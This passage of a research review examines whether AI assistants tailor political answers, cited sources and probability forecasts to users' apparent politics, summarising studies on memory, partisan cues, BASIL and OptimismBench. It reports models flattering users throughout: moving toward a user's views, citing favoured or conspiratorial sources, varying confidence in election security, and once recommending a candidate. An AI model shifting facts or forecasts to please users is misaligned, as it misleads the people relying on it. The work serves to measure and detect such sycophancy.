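where β sets how strongly training holds the assistant to the original model. If β is 0.2, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. An assistant that originally gave the agreeable answer half the time would now give it 88% of the time.

The model also needs information about a rater's political side to agree with the rater about politics. Suppose half the raters are Democrats and half are Republicans, and each group chooses the answer friendlier to its own party 60% of the time. Across all raters, the pro-Democratic answer wins half the comparisons, so it earns no extra reward. But if the conversation reveals the rater's party, the answer friendlier to that party wins 60% of the comparisons, and the assistant can learn to provide it. An assistant with memory can have this information before the user types a new question.

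Nobody outside the companies knows how large the reward for political agreement is. In the survey that Free Systems described, Americans gave their highest ratings to answers that seemed unslanted, which should discourage open flattery. Kelley and Riedl suggest that models also agree with users because they reproduce patterns in their training text, where people talking as equals accommodate each other more than advisers do.

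*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* examines the incentive with an economic model. The AI adviser has more information than the user about a fact that matters to her, and its goal combines accuracy with how well off she feels. It therefore tilts its advice toward what she would like to believe. A user who doesn't realise this mistakes the tilt for information, while one who does can correct for the predictable part but still learns less, because the advice responds less to the facts. For example, a Democrat who knows that her assistant always adds 5 points to her candidate's chances can subtract them. But if it gives her 55% whether the evidence supports 45% or 55%, she can't tell which is right.

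### How an assistant learns a user's politics

ChatGPT users can write custom instructions about themselves, which apply to every conversation. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested these instructions and ChatGPT's memory with three new accounts and found it hard to predict what ChatGPT would save. It saved nothing when they repeated plain statements of a user's views up to ten times. They had to discuss abortion for eight messages before ChatGPT saved a note that the user "strongly supports abortion rights". It then saved one-sentence statements about gun control and diversity programmes immediately. On the Republican account, it saved nothing after eleven messages supporting gun rights.

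Once ChatGPT had the information, its answers to eight questions on other subjects changed. Its answers to the Republican persona used "economy" and "local" more often, and its answers to the Democratic persona used "democracy" and "global" more often. Memory and custom instructions had similar effects. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu compared the answers by hand, so their study shows that a user's views on one subject can affect ChatGPT's answers on another, but it doesn't show how often this happens. They also used GPT-4o, and ChatGPT's memory has changed since.

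Ordinary use can also reveal a person's politics. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. Most of the topics, such as coursework, cooking and travel, had little to do with politics. Two models then guessed each student's political views from the conversations. The students rated GPT 4.1 Mini's guesses as accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Many of the remaining conversations gave the models too little information to make a guess.

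A model may also contain more information about a person's politics than its answers show. Tam, who found a partisan direction inside Llama 3.1 8B, also had the model identify the party of members of Congress from single tweets. It was right 64.4% of the time, although its internal numbers separated the parties much better. The two measures are not directly comparable, and many of the tweets had no political content, but the gap suggests that partisan information can affect an answer even when the model can't reliably name the party.

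Tam then changed the internal numbers along this direction while the model completed sentences. The model wrote that a $15 minimum wage would raise earnings for about 41 million workers when pushed to the left, and that it would cost the average family about $1,200 a year when pushed to the right. It attributed each figure to a think tank with matching politics, and other completions contained invented quotations from real politicians. The push changed the figures as well as the tone, which makes an effect on probabilities more plausible. But Tam applied the push by hand and found the direction in politicians' writing, so the experiment did not show that chatting with a Republican changes the model's internal numbers in the same way.

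### When the user names a party

Törnberg and Schimmel measured how much a one-sentence introduction changed the opinions that AI models gave. In April 2026, they put questions from two political quizzes and a large set of Pew opinion surveys to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and collected 30,990 responses. Some questions had no introduction. Others began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", or the same sentence with "progressive Democrat".

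For the Pew questions, they compared each answer with those of real Democrats and Republicans. They used the 500 questions on which the parties disagreed most.

| Introduction | Share of answers closer to Democrats' (range across six models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The Republican introduction lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats' by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. All six models went from mostly Democratic answers to mostly Republican ones. The Democratic introduction changed the share by only 10 to 17 points.

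The asymmetry is even larger in Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one set of answers would have to move along the response options to match another. On a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance, the Republican introduction moved the answers 0.081 closer to Republicans', about eight times as far as the Democratic introduction moved them toward Democrats' (0.010).

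One explanation is a ceiling effect, since a model that already sides with Democrats on 75% of questions can gain at most 25 points but can lose 75. If training had instead made models resist conservative cues, the most left-leaning models should have moved least after the Republican introduction, but they moved most (r = 0.80). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a correlation that strong among only six models would arise by chance about one time in eighteen. The pattern would also appear if every model ended up in roughly the same place, because the ones that started further left would have to move further.

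Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models assume a particular kind of person is asking, even when a question has no introduction. When asked to describe the likely questioner, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic in 94% of responses. When asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear, they chose the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time with no introduction, 87% after the Democratic introduction and 19% after the Republican one. A model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong, but these guesses follow the same pattern as the opinions.

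A model could also interpret the introduction "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift. However, they saw a smaller version of the same pattern when the questioner claimed to be a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation or the liberal Center for American Progress, and it would be odd to read a job title as a request for role-play.

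Models also responded to cues about the user during the 2024 election. A Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of 16 million chatbot answers about that election found that models can be "sensitive to steering" (as reported in Fortune, 2025).

Most of the Pew questions ask for opinions, which have no correct answer, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a model that gives a Republican a conservative opinion is flattering him or serving him well. Forecasts have a clearer standard, because the same polls support the same probability whichever party the user votes for.

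### When the user only argues

Few people tell a chatbot which party they support. In *AI Pandering* (2026), Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues simulated users who never named their ideology but argued for recognisable views on immigration, vaccines and elections. They used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 to play five personas, from the far right to the anti-establishment left, in three tones. DeepSeek held 100 sets of conversations for each combination of persona and tone, with both ChatGPT and Grok.

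The chatbots moved toward the simulated user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations. They also recommended different news sources to different users. Grok made 60% of its recommendations of left-wing outlets to the most left-wing persona and 52% of its recommendations of right-wing outlets to the most right-wing one. An even split among the five personas would have given each 20%. Restaurant recommendations also varied, with ChatGPT suggesting health food most often to the left-wing activist.

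At the end of each session, the researchers asked the same factual questions in the same words. One was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT answered with a plain "no" in over 85% of conversations with liberals and centrists, but in only about 60–70% of those with the far-right persona. The other answers usually mentioned concerns or allegations before explaining that investigators had found no evidence. ChatGPT almost always told everyone "no" when asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, and its account of the main cause of global warming did not vary with the user's politics either.

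Bisbee and colleagues also asked for a rating, from 0 to 100, of how confident we can be that the 2020 elections were secure. ChatGPT's rating varied with the user's apparent ideology, even between the two conservative personas. Grok's also varied, though its averages were all roughly 80 or higher. This is the closest these studies came to measuring a forecast, because it shows stated confidence changing with the user. But the question was about the security of a past election, which officials and courts had examined for years, not about a candidate's chance of winning a future one.

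Bisbee and colleagues regard their results as a likely upper bound. The simulated users stated their views more clearly and consistently than most people do, which made their politics easy to infer. They were also trying to win an argument, so some of the chatbot's agreement may have resulted from ordinary persuasion. DeepSeek decided when the chatbot had come to agree. In most combinations of persona, tone and topic, GPT-4o judged that the simulated users had kept their original position in over 85% of conversations.

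The chatbots adapted quickly, and longer conversations added little. Bisbee and colleagues measured how similar each reply was in meaning to the user's message, on a scale where 1 means identical. Similarity rose by 0.0016 with each further turn, so ten more turns would add less than 0.02.

### Real accounts before the midterms

Real users' chat histories are much messier. The Algorithms+Elections Project recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races (Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine) and ran its test from 31 October to 3 November 2026. Participants installed a browser extension that sent election questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts. The questions covered candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news and how to vote.

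The extension asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off, to show how much answers differ when the setting stays the same. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, then rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans), without being told which answers had used memory.

With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations, which is less than 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. The effect was statistically significant (p < 0.05), but the analysis is preliminary.

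Some individual answers changed much more. When a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked how to vote in the Senate race, the answer was neutral with memory off, but with memory on it scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The judges found an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. Most of the slant came from what the answers emphasised. The researchers found no substantial differences in tone or in the sources ChatGPT cited.

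The average over 160 people may understate the effect among those whose politics could be inferred from ChatGPT's memory. If that was possible for only half of them, the shift for that half would be about 0.20 standard deviations. That is still small, so missing information alone can't explain why the effect was so much weaker than in the experiments with stated parties.

### One remembered sentence

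Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, found that memory affects an assistant's sources. His test system let him change one remembered sentence while holding everything else constant. Six OpenAI and Anthropic models answered five questions about the midterms. For each question, all the models could search only the same ten articles. Three of the articles leaned left, three were centrist, three leaned right and one made a false or conspiratorial claim. He tested ten versions of the memory and ran each combination of model, question and memory ten times, for 3,000 trials.

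A sentence saying that the user likes to read a particular publisher had the strongest effect. That publisher appeared among the first three cited sources in 33 to 39 more answers per 100. A sentence identifying the user as a Republican also moved the sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A sentence identifying the user as a Democrat had a smaller, statistically insignificant effect. The models' first citations already leaned left without any memory, so a ceiling effect may again explain the difference.

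Hagar also tried indirect cues. College professor is among the most Democratic occupations in the United States and real estate broker among the most Republican, but a memory that the user had one of these jobs made no significant difference. A memory that the user keeps a houseplant, which Hagar included as a placebo, also made no significant difference.

Another memory described a user who distrusts the mainstream media and is developing a theory about problems with the midterms. It led the models to cite sources further to the right, and to cite a false or conspiratorial article in six more answers out of 100. Most of this increase came from Claude Opus 5.5, which cited such articles in 54% of its answers, up from 24%. The three OpenAI models never cited them. The models may have cited some of these articles to correct false claims rather than endorse them.

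The Princeton group may have found no similar change in sources because its participants' memories were so different from the ones Hagar used. Hagar gave his models one short sentence immediately before the question, whereas a real account may contain hundreds of details about work, health and holidays. His system also differs from ChatGPT, which has its own search tool and hidden instructions. His results show the effect of a memory that is prominent and relevant.

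### Agreement in advice and argument

Studies outside politics suggest that how an assistant uses a memory matters a lot. Jain and colleagues gave models ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged that the person asking was wrong in all ten cases. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

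| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

The memory profile summarized the same conversations, so it contained no new information about the user. But it came with an instruction to personalize the answer, which Jain and colleagues think may have mattered more than the information itself. Not every model followed the pattern. GPT 5.1 did not change significantly with either kind of context, while Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable with the full conversations but not with the profile.

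The researchers also had two models explain government policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's conversation history. The students rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a four-point scale. Including the history raised the ratings by about 0.25 to 0.5 points, but only when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. Users who never reveal their politics may therefore see little change.

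Kelley and Riedl found that personalization can make a model more independent. They gave nine models short descriptions of a user's age, education, job and personality, with no instruction about how to use them. When the user asked for personal advice, the personalized answer usually challenged her framing of the problem more than the unpersonalized answer did. In moral conflicts from the same Reddit forum, personalization did not change how much blame the models assigned. Since Jain and colleagues told the models to personalize and Kelley and Riedl did not, the instruction could explain why their results differ.

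Debates produced the opposite result. Each model defended a position, and the user then agreed or disagreed strongly. The personalized reply was more open to the user's view, and less confident, in about 70% of comparisons. In longer debates, models switched sides more often when the user built her arguments around her own life and feelings, but a description of her alone did not have this effect.

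In both situations, the personalized answers were warmer and more tentative. A user could easily mistake this for agreement, as could a researcher who measures only tone. Kelley and Riedl also gave the models multiple-choice questions in law and philosophy and had the user insist on a wrong answer. Adding a personal description did not systematically make the models more likely to give in. The descriptions never mentioned a political party, so these results don't show how a model treats a partisan who insists that her candidate will win.

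### Why the effects range from large to small

The four political studies differ in several ways at once, so no single difference can explain their results.

| Study | Who asked | What the model knew | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel | Researchers | A stated party | Opinions chosen from a list | Republican cue moved 28–62% of answers across the party line |
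| Bisbee and colleagues | Simulated users | Views argued at length | Agreement, sources and confidence in facts | Moved toward the user in 60–90% of conversations |
| Hagar | Researchers | One remembered sentence | Cited sources | Republican cue replaced a left-leaning source in about one answer in five |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | 160 real users | Whatever ChatGPT had stored | Slant of answers | Moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's party |

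A clear cue has more effect than a vague one. Hagar changed only the remembered sentence, and found that a stated Republican identity had an effect but a typically Republican job did not. A user can also make her politics clear without naming a party, as the simulated users did by arguing about vaccines and elections for several turns.

How much an assistant's answers change with the user also depends on the type of question. Reasonable people disagree about whether the government should do more about poverty, so there is little reason for a model to give everyone the same answer. There is far more evidence on whether vaccines do more harm than good, and ChatGPT barely changed its answer to that question for anyone. Most of the Princeton questions were about candidates' positions and recent news, where sources limit what an accurate answer can contain.

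Multiple-choice questions can also make a small change look large. Suppose a cue about the user moves a model's probabilities for two options from 52–48 to 48–52. If the model always picks the more probable option, its answer reverses. Törnberg and Schimmel usually got the same letter when they repeated a question, so their models behaved somewhat like this. This helps explain how up to 62% of answers could cross the party line when the average distance moved was only 0.081. A model that has to name the winner of a close Senate race could similarly switch candidates, even if its probability for the Democrat moved only from 51% to 49%.

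The main difference between real users and simulated ones is that real users talk about more unrelated topics. A student who asks about statistics homework and car repairs gives the assistant few political cues and many irrelevant ones. The Princeton result is probably the best guide for most people who ask an occasional question about an election. The larger effects are more relevant to people who discuss politics with an assistant every day, as the Ohio volunteer does.

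### How a forecast could move

None of these results shows that a user's politics changes a model's forecast, but they suggest when it might. A single request for a probability resembles the factual and advisory questions on which models held firm. A user who keeps insisting that her candidate is winning is having something closer to a debate, and the model may then shift its forecast toward her view.

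The asymmetry between the parties may not appear in forecasts. Republicans moved the models' opinions further because those opinions started on the left. A forecast based on polls starts from the polling average, which favours Democrats in some races and Republicans in others. A forecast near 50% has equal room to move in either direction.

More specifically, an assistant's choice of sources could shift its forecasts towards what the user hopes for. Suppose that left-leaning articles give the Democrat a 60% chance on average and right-leaning ones give him 40%. If an assistant averages three articles, replacing a left-leaning one with a right-leaning one lowers its forecast by 20/3, or about 6.7 points. At Hagar's rate of one replacement in every five answers, the forecasts a Republican sees would be about 1.3 points lower on average. The effect could be larger if the user's favourite publisher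 is very partisan, and zero if the model uses all ten articles for its forecast but cites only the ones the user will like.

One of Hagar's five questions was which party would win the Senate majority. He scored the citations in the answers but not the predictions. Six models, ten versions of the memory and ten repetitions gave 600 answers to this question, including 60 for a user remembered as a Democrat and 60 for one remembered as a Republican. If the answers contain percentages that vary with a standard deviation of about 5 points, 60 per party would be enough to detect a drift of about 3 points.

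## Whether a wish moves a model's probability

Tailoring can change which side an assistant's answers favour, but the argument for drift also needs its fourth premise, that tailoring changes the assistant's probabilities too. Nobody appears to have tested this with political forecasts, but several groups have measured how a model's probabilities change when a user states an opinion, or when the model plays someone who wants a particular result. Their questions are about negotiations, football games and exams, so the results can show whether such an effect exists but not how large it would be in an election.

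### A user's opinion is also evidence

Suppose the Ohio volunteer tells her assistant that she expects the Democrat to win, and its forecast rises. The increase may be flattery, but it may also be justified, because she lives in the state and talks to voters every week. Telling these apart requires an estimate of how much her confidence should raise the forecast.

Suppose that supporters expect victory 85% of the time when their candidate is going to win, and 75% of the time when he is going to lose. If the assistant puts the Democrat's chance at 50% before it hears from her, Bayes' rule gives a new forecast of

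(0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 53%

Her confidence should raise the assistant's forecast by only 3 points, from 50% to 53%, because supporters are almost as confident before a defeat as before a victory. If the assistant goes up to 60%, the other 7 points are sycophancy.

A pessimistic supporter's opinion should change the forecast much more. At the same rates, supporters expect defeat in 15% of the races their candidate wins and 25% of the races their candidate loses, so if a Democrat expects defeat, the forecast of a Democratic win should fall to 37.5%. If Republicans behave the same way, the reasonable forecasts are as follows.

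| User | What the user expects | Reasonable forecast for the Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Democrat wins | 53.1% |
| Democrat | Democrat loses | 37.5% |
| Republican | Democrat wins | 62.5% |
| Republican | Democrat loses | 46.9% |

Even an assistant with no sycophancy should give a confident Democrat and a confident Republican forecasts about 6 points apart. A tester who compared only these two users could mistake that gap for sycophancy.

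The figures are for an assistant that has no other information about the race. The volunteer's confidence probably comes partly from the polls, so an assistant that already has those polls should change its probability by less than 3 points.

A user's stated hope is a cleaner test of wishful thinking than a stated belief because it provides almost no evidence about the outcome. Supporters want their candidate to win whether or not he is going to, so an assistant's forecast should not change when a user writes only that she hopes for a Democratic victory. Most research on sycophancy, however, uses stated beliefs.

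### The same opinion from a user and from a stranger

One way to separate flattery from learning is to change whose opinion the model reads. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) developed such a test in *Quantifying Sycophancy as Deviations from Bayesian Rationality in LLMs*, and named it BASIL in a revised version. In one task, the model reads part of a conversation and forecasts the probability of an outcome, such as a deal in a negotiation over how to divide some items or a personal attack in a dispute between Wikipedia editors.

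The researchers then add a reason to expect that ending. In a negotiation, it might be that both speakers are willing to compromise. The model gives its probability under three conditions:

- with no opinion, it learns only that both speakers are willing to compromise;
- with a third party's opinion, it reads that a named person expects a deal for that reason;
- with the user's opinion, it reads the same sentence with "I believe" in place of the person's name.

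If the stranger and the user are equally good judges, the model should give the same answer to both. Real users sometimes know more than strangers, but nothing in these prompts suggests that either person has special knowledge.

BASIL also checks whether the model's answer fits its other answers. The model gives separate probabilities for a deal, for a willingness to compromise, and for a willingness to compromise if there is a deal. Bayes' rule combines them:

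P(deal | compromise) = P(compromise | deal) × P(deal) / P(compromise)

If the model puts these at 50%, 40% and 60%, its answer after learning about the compromise should be 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 75%. The check works even when nobody knows how the conversation ended. But it gives no weight to the opinion itself, so comparing the stranger with the user measures sycophancy better.

Atwell and colleagues report that comparison as a change in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The table below converts each change into the percentage a model would give with the user's opinion if it would have given 50% with the stranger's. The researchers asked the model for a percentage once, asked for it several times, or asked how many times out of ten it would predict the outcome.

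| Model | Percentage, asked once | Percentage, asked several times | Times out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76% | 62% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63% | 61% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 57% | 50% |
| Phi 4 14B | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60% | 64% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54% | 54% | 57% |

Sixteen of the 18 results are above 50%, so models usually give an opinion extra weight because it is the user's. The amount varies widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 4 to 7 points, while the smallest Llama model moved 26 points toward the user with one way of asking and 19 points away with another.

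These figures combine conversation forecasting with judgments about whether actions are moral or socially acceptable, so the effect on forecasts alone could be larger or smaller. An earlier version of the paper reports one result for forecasting alone, that models tended to react too strongly to new evidence about how a conversation would end.

The models were also poor forecasters. When asked directly, they gave initial probabilities with a Brier score of about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. A model with little idea of the answer may depend more on the user's opinion. The systems that now match superforecasters might resist that opinion better, but nobody has run BASIL on them.

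Sycophancy sometimes made the answers more consistent with Bayes' rule. Suppose the correct answer is 75% and the model's estimate is 65% after reading the stranger's opinion. If the user's opinion raises the estimate to 80%, the error falls from 10 points to 5, even though that opinion was a bad reason to change the estimate. Atwell and colleagues found that the user's opinion reduced the error where models had reacted too weakly to the evidence and increased it where they had reacted too strongly. An accuracy test could therefore give a sycophantic model a good score.

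The researchers also tried to remove the effect by fine-tuning small Llama models to give consistent probabilities in all three conditions. For the 1B model, whether this appeared to work depended on how they asked the question. The effect of the user's opinion fell from 1.16 to 0.03 in log odds when they asked for a percentage once, but rose from 0.48 to 0.77 when they asked several times.

All of these users stated a belief. The earlier version of the paper tested something closer to a wish. It attributed the opinion to a third party, then added that the user had taken part in the conversation or had carried out the action the model was judging. When the researchers asked directly, adding the user's involvement raised the average probability by less than 2 points in three models and by about 5 in Phi 4. People presumably want to hear that what they did was moral, so these small effects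 suggest that a personal stake matters less than a stated opinion. But participants in a conversation don't always want the outcome in question, especially when it is a personal attack.

### Models that play a hopeful fan

*Investigating Motivated Inference in Large Language Models* (Yongsatianchot and Marsella, 2025) tested whether desire itself changes a model's probability estimate. The study gave four models situations with uncertain outcomes, such as a ball drawn from an urn, a hurricane, a football game or a game of Quidditch from the Harry Potter novels. Every prompt included the average probability from a set of simulations, for example 50%. A model without wishful thinking should repeat that number.

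The researchers varied how much was at stake and for whom. Some prompts had no character, some told the model to imagine itself in the situation, and some assigned it an identity, such as Taylor, a 45-year-old professional in Florida. The outcome ranged from highly undesirable to highly desirable for that person.

Most answers stayed near the stated probability. When the simulations put it at 50%, only two of the four models gave clearly higher answers for outcomes their character wanted and lower answers for those it didn't, and only when they played a named character in a sports scenario. None of the models did this with the urn.

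In a follow-up, the researchers used only the urn but added six more models and stronger prompts. They told each model to consider human biases and let the character's emotions guide it, and in one version they added that the character felt "really hopeful". Three of the ten models then showed wishful thinking.

| Model | Situation | Outcome wanted | Outcome not wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Football, named character | 66.5% | 40.0% |
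| DeepSeek V3 | Quidditch, named character | 62.5% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 3 | Urn, emotional prompt | 65.7% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Urn, emotional prompt | 61.5% | 38.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking | Urn, emotional prompt | 52.5% | 45.0% |

Where gaps appear, they are large. Claude Sonnet 3.7's answers about football differed by 26.5 points depending on which result its character wanted, similar to the gap between committed Obama supporters and opponents in 2008. The prompt stated a probability of 50%, so giving a model a clear number does not always prevent wishful answers.

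Unlike these models, an ordinary assistant has no character to play, and the hopes are its user's. A model told to be Taylor may answer as Taylor would without sharing Taylor's confidence. The experiment shows that models can reproduce wishful thinking but mostly don't do so unprompted.

The result is more relevant to an assistant with a partisan identity. If a campaign's standing instructions began "You are a proud Ohio Democrat", a volunteer who asked about the Senate race might get the answer that persona would give. The researchers ran each condition only ten times and did not test whether small changes in wording would alter the results. All ten models date from early 2025 or before.

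### Motivated reasoning with and without a role

Motivated reasoning, a broader idea than wishful thinking, means processing information in a way that leads to a conclusion one wants, such as that one's own party has the better energy policy. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four political experiments on ten models, without assigning the models an identity. In one of the original experiments, people learned which party supported an energy law. Those who expected to have to justify their party affiliation then agreed with their party more.

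The models did not follow the human pattern. Pate and colleagues compared the average answers of people and models across the conditions of each experiment. The closest match was a rank correlation of 0.53, for GPT-4o mini in the energy experiment, and several correlations were close to zero or negative. The weak match is not very surprising, because models have no party, so a reminder of one's party can have little effect on them.

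Unlike those prompts, the ones in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) assigned models a party. Playing partisans while reacting to real political messages pushed the models' endorsements further apart, particularly for messages that used persuasion techniques. A community's forum posts are full of such messages, so an assistant with a partisan role might accept a boast about the coming election more readily than a neutral assistant would.

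A model's role can also change which facts it includes. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a model summarising a case for a defence attorney leaves out facts that hurt the defence. If an assistant left out unfavourable polls when summarising them before a forecast, the forecast could be too optimistic even if the assistant calculated the probability correctly from the remaining polls.

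All this work measured opinions, endorsements or summaries. For probabilities, the broadest evidence suggests that advanced models are fairly resistant to human biases. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) ran experiments from psychology and economics on several families of models. Large advanced models often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs, but answers to questions about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, became more human-like as models advanced. Telling a model to make rational decisions also reduced its biases.

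A forecast is a belief, so these results count against the fourth premise. But a rational answer to a textbook problem doesn't rule out sycophancy, because such problems rarely include a user who wants a particular answer.

### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

A model might also favour good outcomes regardless of who is asking. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, looked for such a tilt in 16 models with 60 pairs of questions. Each pair describes one situation, such as a student preparing for an exam. The model gives the probability that the student will pass and, separately, the probability that she won't. The researchers then calculate

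skew = P(good) − (100 − P(bad))

A consistent model has a skew of zero because its two answers add up to 100%. A model that gives 65% for passing and 45% for failing has a skew of 65 − (100 − 45) = +10. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. Of the 16 models, 14 were optimistic, with skews from +4.2 to +16.6. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7).

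The formula has a serious problem because it equals P(good) + P(bad) − 100, which treats good and bad outcomes identically. Suppose the student's true chance of passing is 50%. An optimistic model that gives 70% for passing and 30% for failing has a skew of zero, while a pessimistic model that gives 45% for passing and 65% for failing has a skew of +10 and counts as optimistic.

The average answers of six models show that this matters in practice.

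| Model | Average for good outcomes | Average for bad outcomes | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 |

Three of the five models with a positive skew gave bad outcomes a higher average probability than good ones. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4 mini inflates both answers. The benchmark's main result is better described as a tendency to overstate the probability of whatever outcome the question mentions.

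That tendency could still give partisans hopeful forecasts. A Democrat is likely to ask whether the Democrat will win, and a Republican whether the Republican will. If a model gives each candidate a 55% chance, the Democrat reads that the Democratic candidate has a 55% chance, while the Republican infers that the same candidate has a 45% chance. This 10-point gap equals the skew, and it requires no memory, profile or partisan training. It is not drift, because the two users asked different questions, but it affects them in the same way.

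A general tilt toward good outcomes would have no such effect. A Democratic victory is good news for one Ohioan and bad news for the other, so the tilt alone gives no reason to raise or lower the Democrat's chances. It becomes partisan only if the model uses the user's view of what is good.

Cho and Koshiyama tried to rule out sycophancy by changing whose situation the model was judging. The situation belonged to an unnamed person, to the model itself ("You are in this situation"), or to a close friend who wanted advice. This made a difference of less than 2 points in both models they tested. But no prompt mentioned a political preference or stated what anyone hoped for. If they measured the difference as a change in skew, the check could also miss sycophancy. A model that raised a friend's chance of passing by 5 points and lowered the chance of failing by 5 would have the same skew as before.

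The benchmark's comparison of models before and after further training is more informative. A base model has only learned to predict text, and a company trains it further into the version that chats with users. This training lowered the skew in all five pairs of Alibaba's Qwen models and raised it in all four pairs of Meta's Llama models. For example, the skew fell from +16.1 to −0.1 for Qwen3-14B and rose from −3.1 to +12.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

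Cho and Koshiyama hypothesize that Meta's training gave more weight to helpfulness and Alibaba's to truthfulness. In any case, a company's training choices can change probabilities by more than 10 points on nonpolitical questions. The same partisan instructions might therefore shift two assistants' probabilities by very different amounts.

The skew disappeared when the question stated a base rate. For example, when told that a graduate programme admits 25% of applicants, every model gave 25% for admission and 75% for rejection. This supports the idea that outside evidence can stop a user's hopes from shifting a forecast, but it is an easy test because the answer is in the question. If the question instead gives a poll with the Democrat ahead by 2 points, the model has to estimate how often such a lead produces a victory, and the user's hopes could influence that estimate.

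When there was no base rate, adding one sentence of good news, such as that a startup had kept several customers, raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 13 to 15 points. One sentence of bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. Such details are evidence, and the benchmark has no correct answer for how much they should count. A campaign volunteer, though, has many more encouraging stories about her own side than about the other. If each story raises an assistant's estimate by 10 points or more, she can make its forecast hopeful without asking it to agree with her.

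### Why election results cannot reveal drift

Atwell and colleagues found that scoring forecasts against results is a poor way to detect sycophancy, since changes in a model's consistency with Bayes' rule were only weakly related to changes in its Brier score. Scoring also works poorly for a purely statistical reason, which applies even to a model that is perfectly calibrated until it starts flattering its users.

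Let q be the true probability that the Democrat wins, and let Y be 1 if he does and 0 if he doesn't. A calibrated assistant forecasts q, and a tilted one forecasts q + δ. The tilted forecast's extra Brier penalty in a single race is

(q + δ − Y)² − (q − Y)² = δ² + 2δ(q − Y)

Y equals q on average, so the last term averages to zero and the expected penalty is δ². For a tilt of 10 percentage points, the expected penalty is 0.1² = 0.01.

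In any single race, though, the last term is much larger than the penalty. Its standard deviation is 2δ√(q(1 − q)), which at even odds is simply δ, or 0.1. The noise is ten times the size of the effect. Averaging over n independent races reduces the standard error to δ/√n, so the penalty stands two standard errors above zero when

δ² = 2δ/√n, which gives n = 4/δ²

For a 10-point tilt, n is 400. Even with 400 races, the measured penalty would fall below that threshold by chance about half the time, and detecting the tilt 80% of the time would take almost 800 races.

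Counting victories takes fewer races than comparing Brier scores. If an assistant gives a candidate a 60% chance in every race when the true chance is 50%, counting victories can distinguish the two in about 100 races. Comparing the Brier scores of a 60% forecast and a 50% forecast takes four times as many. The two forecasts score equally when candidates win 55% of the time, so the test must distinguish 50% from 55%, and halving the gap quadruples the number of races needed.

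Elections can't supply numbers like these. Few races are close, and close races held on the same day tend to go the same way when the polls are wrong. If the results of any two races have a correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of races on one day gives no more information than five independent ones.

A tester who wants to know only whether the audience matters can avoid the problem by asking the same question on behalf of two audiences. The result of the race affects both forecasts equally, so it cancels out when they are compared, leaving only the variation between repeated answers as noise. If answers vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs per audience give a standard error of 5 × √(2/2) = 5 points for the difference between the two averages. A 10-point drift is then two standard errors above zero after four answers, which the tester can collect in one afternoon.

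| Size of the shift | Independent results needed to compare Brier scores | Independent results needed to count victories | Runs per audience on one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 400 | 8 |
| 10 points | 400 | 100 | 2 |
| 20 points | 100 | 25 | 1 |

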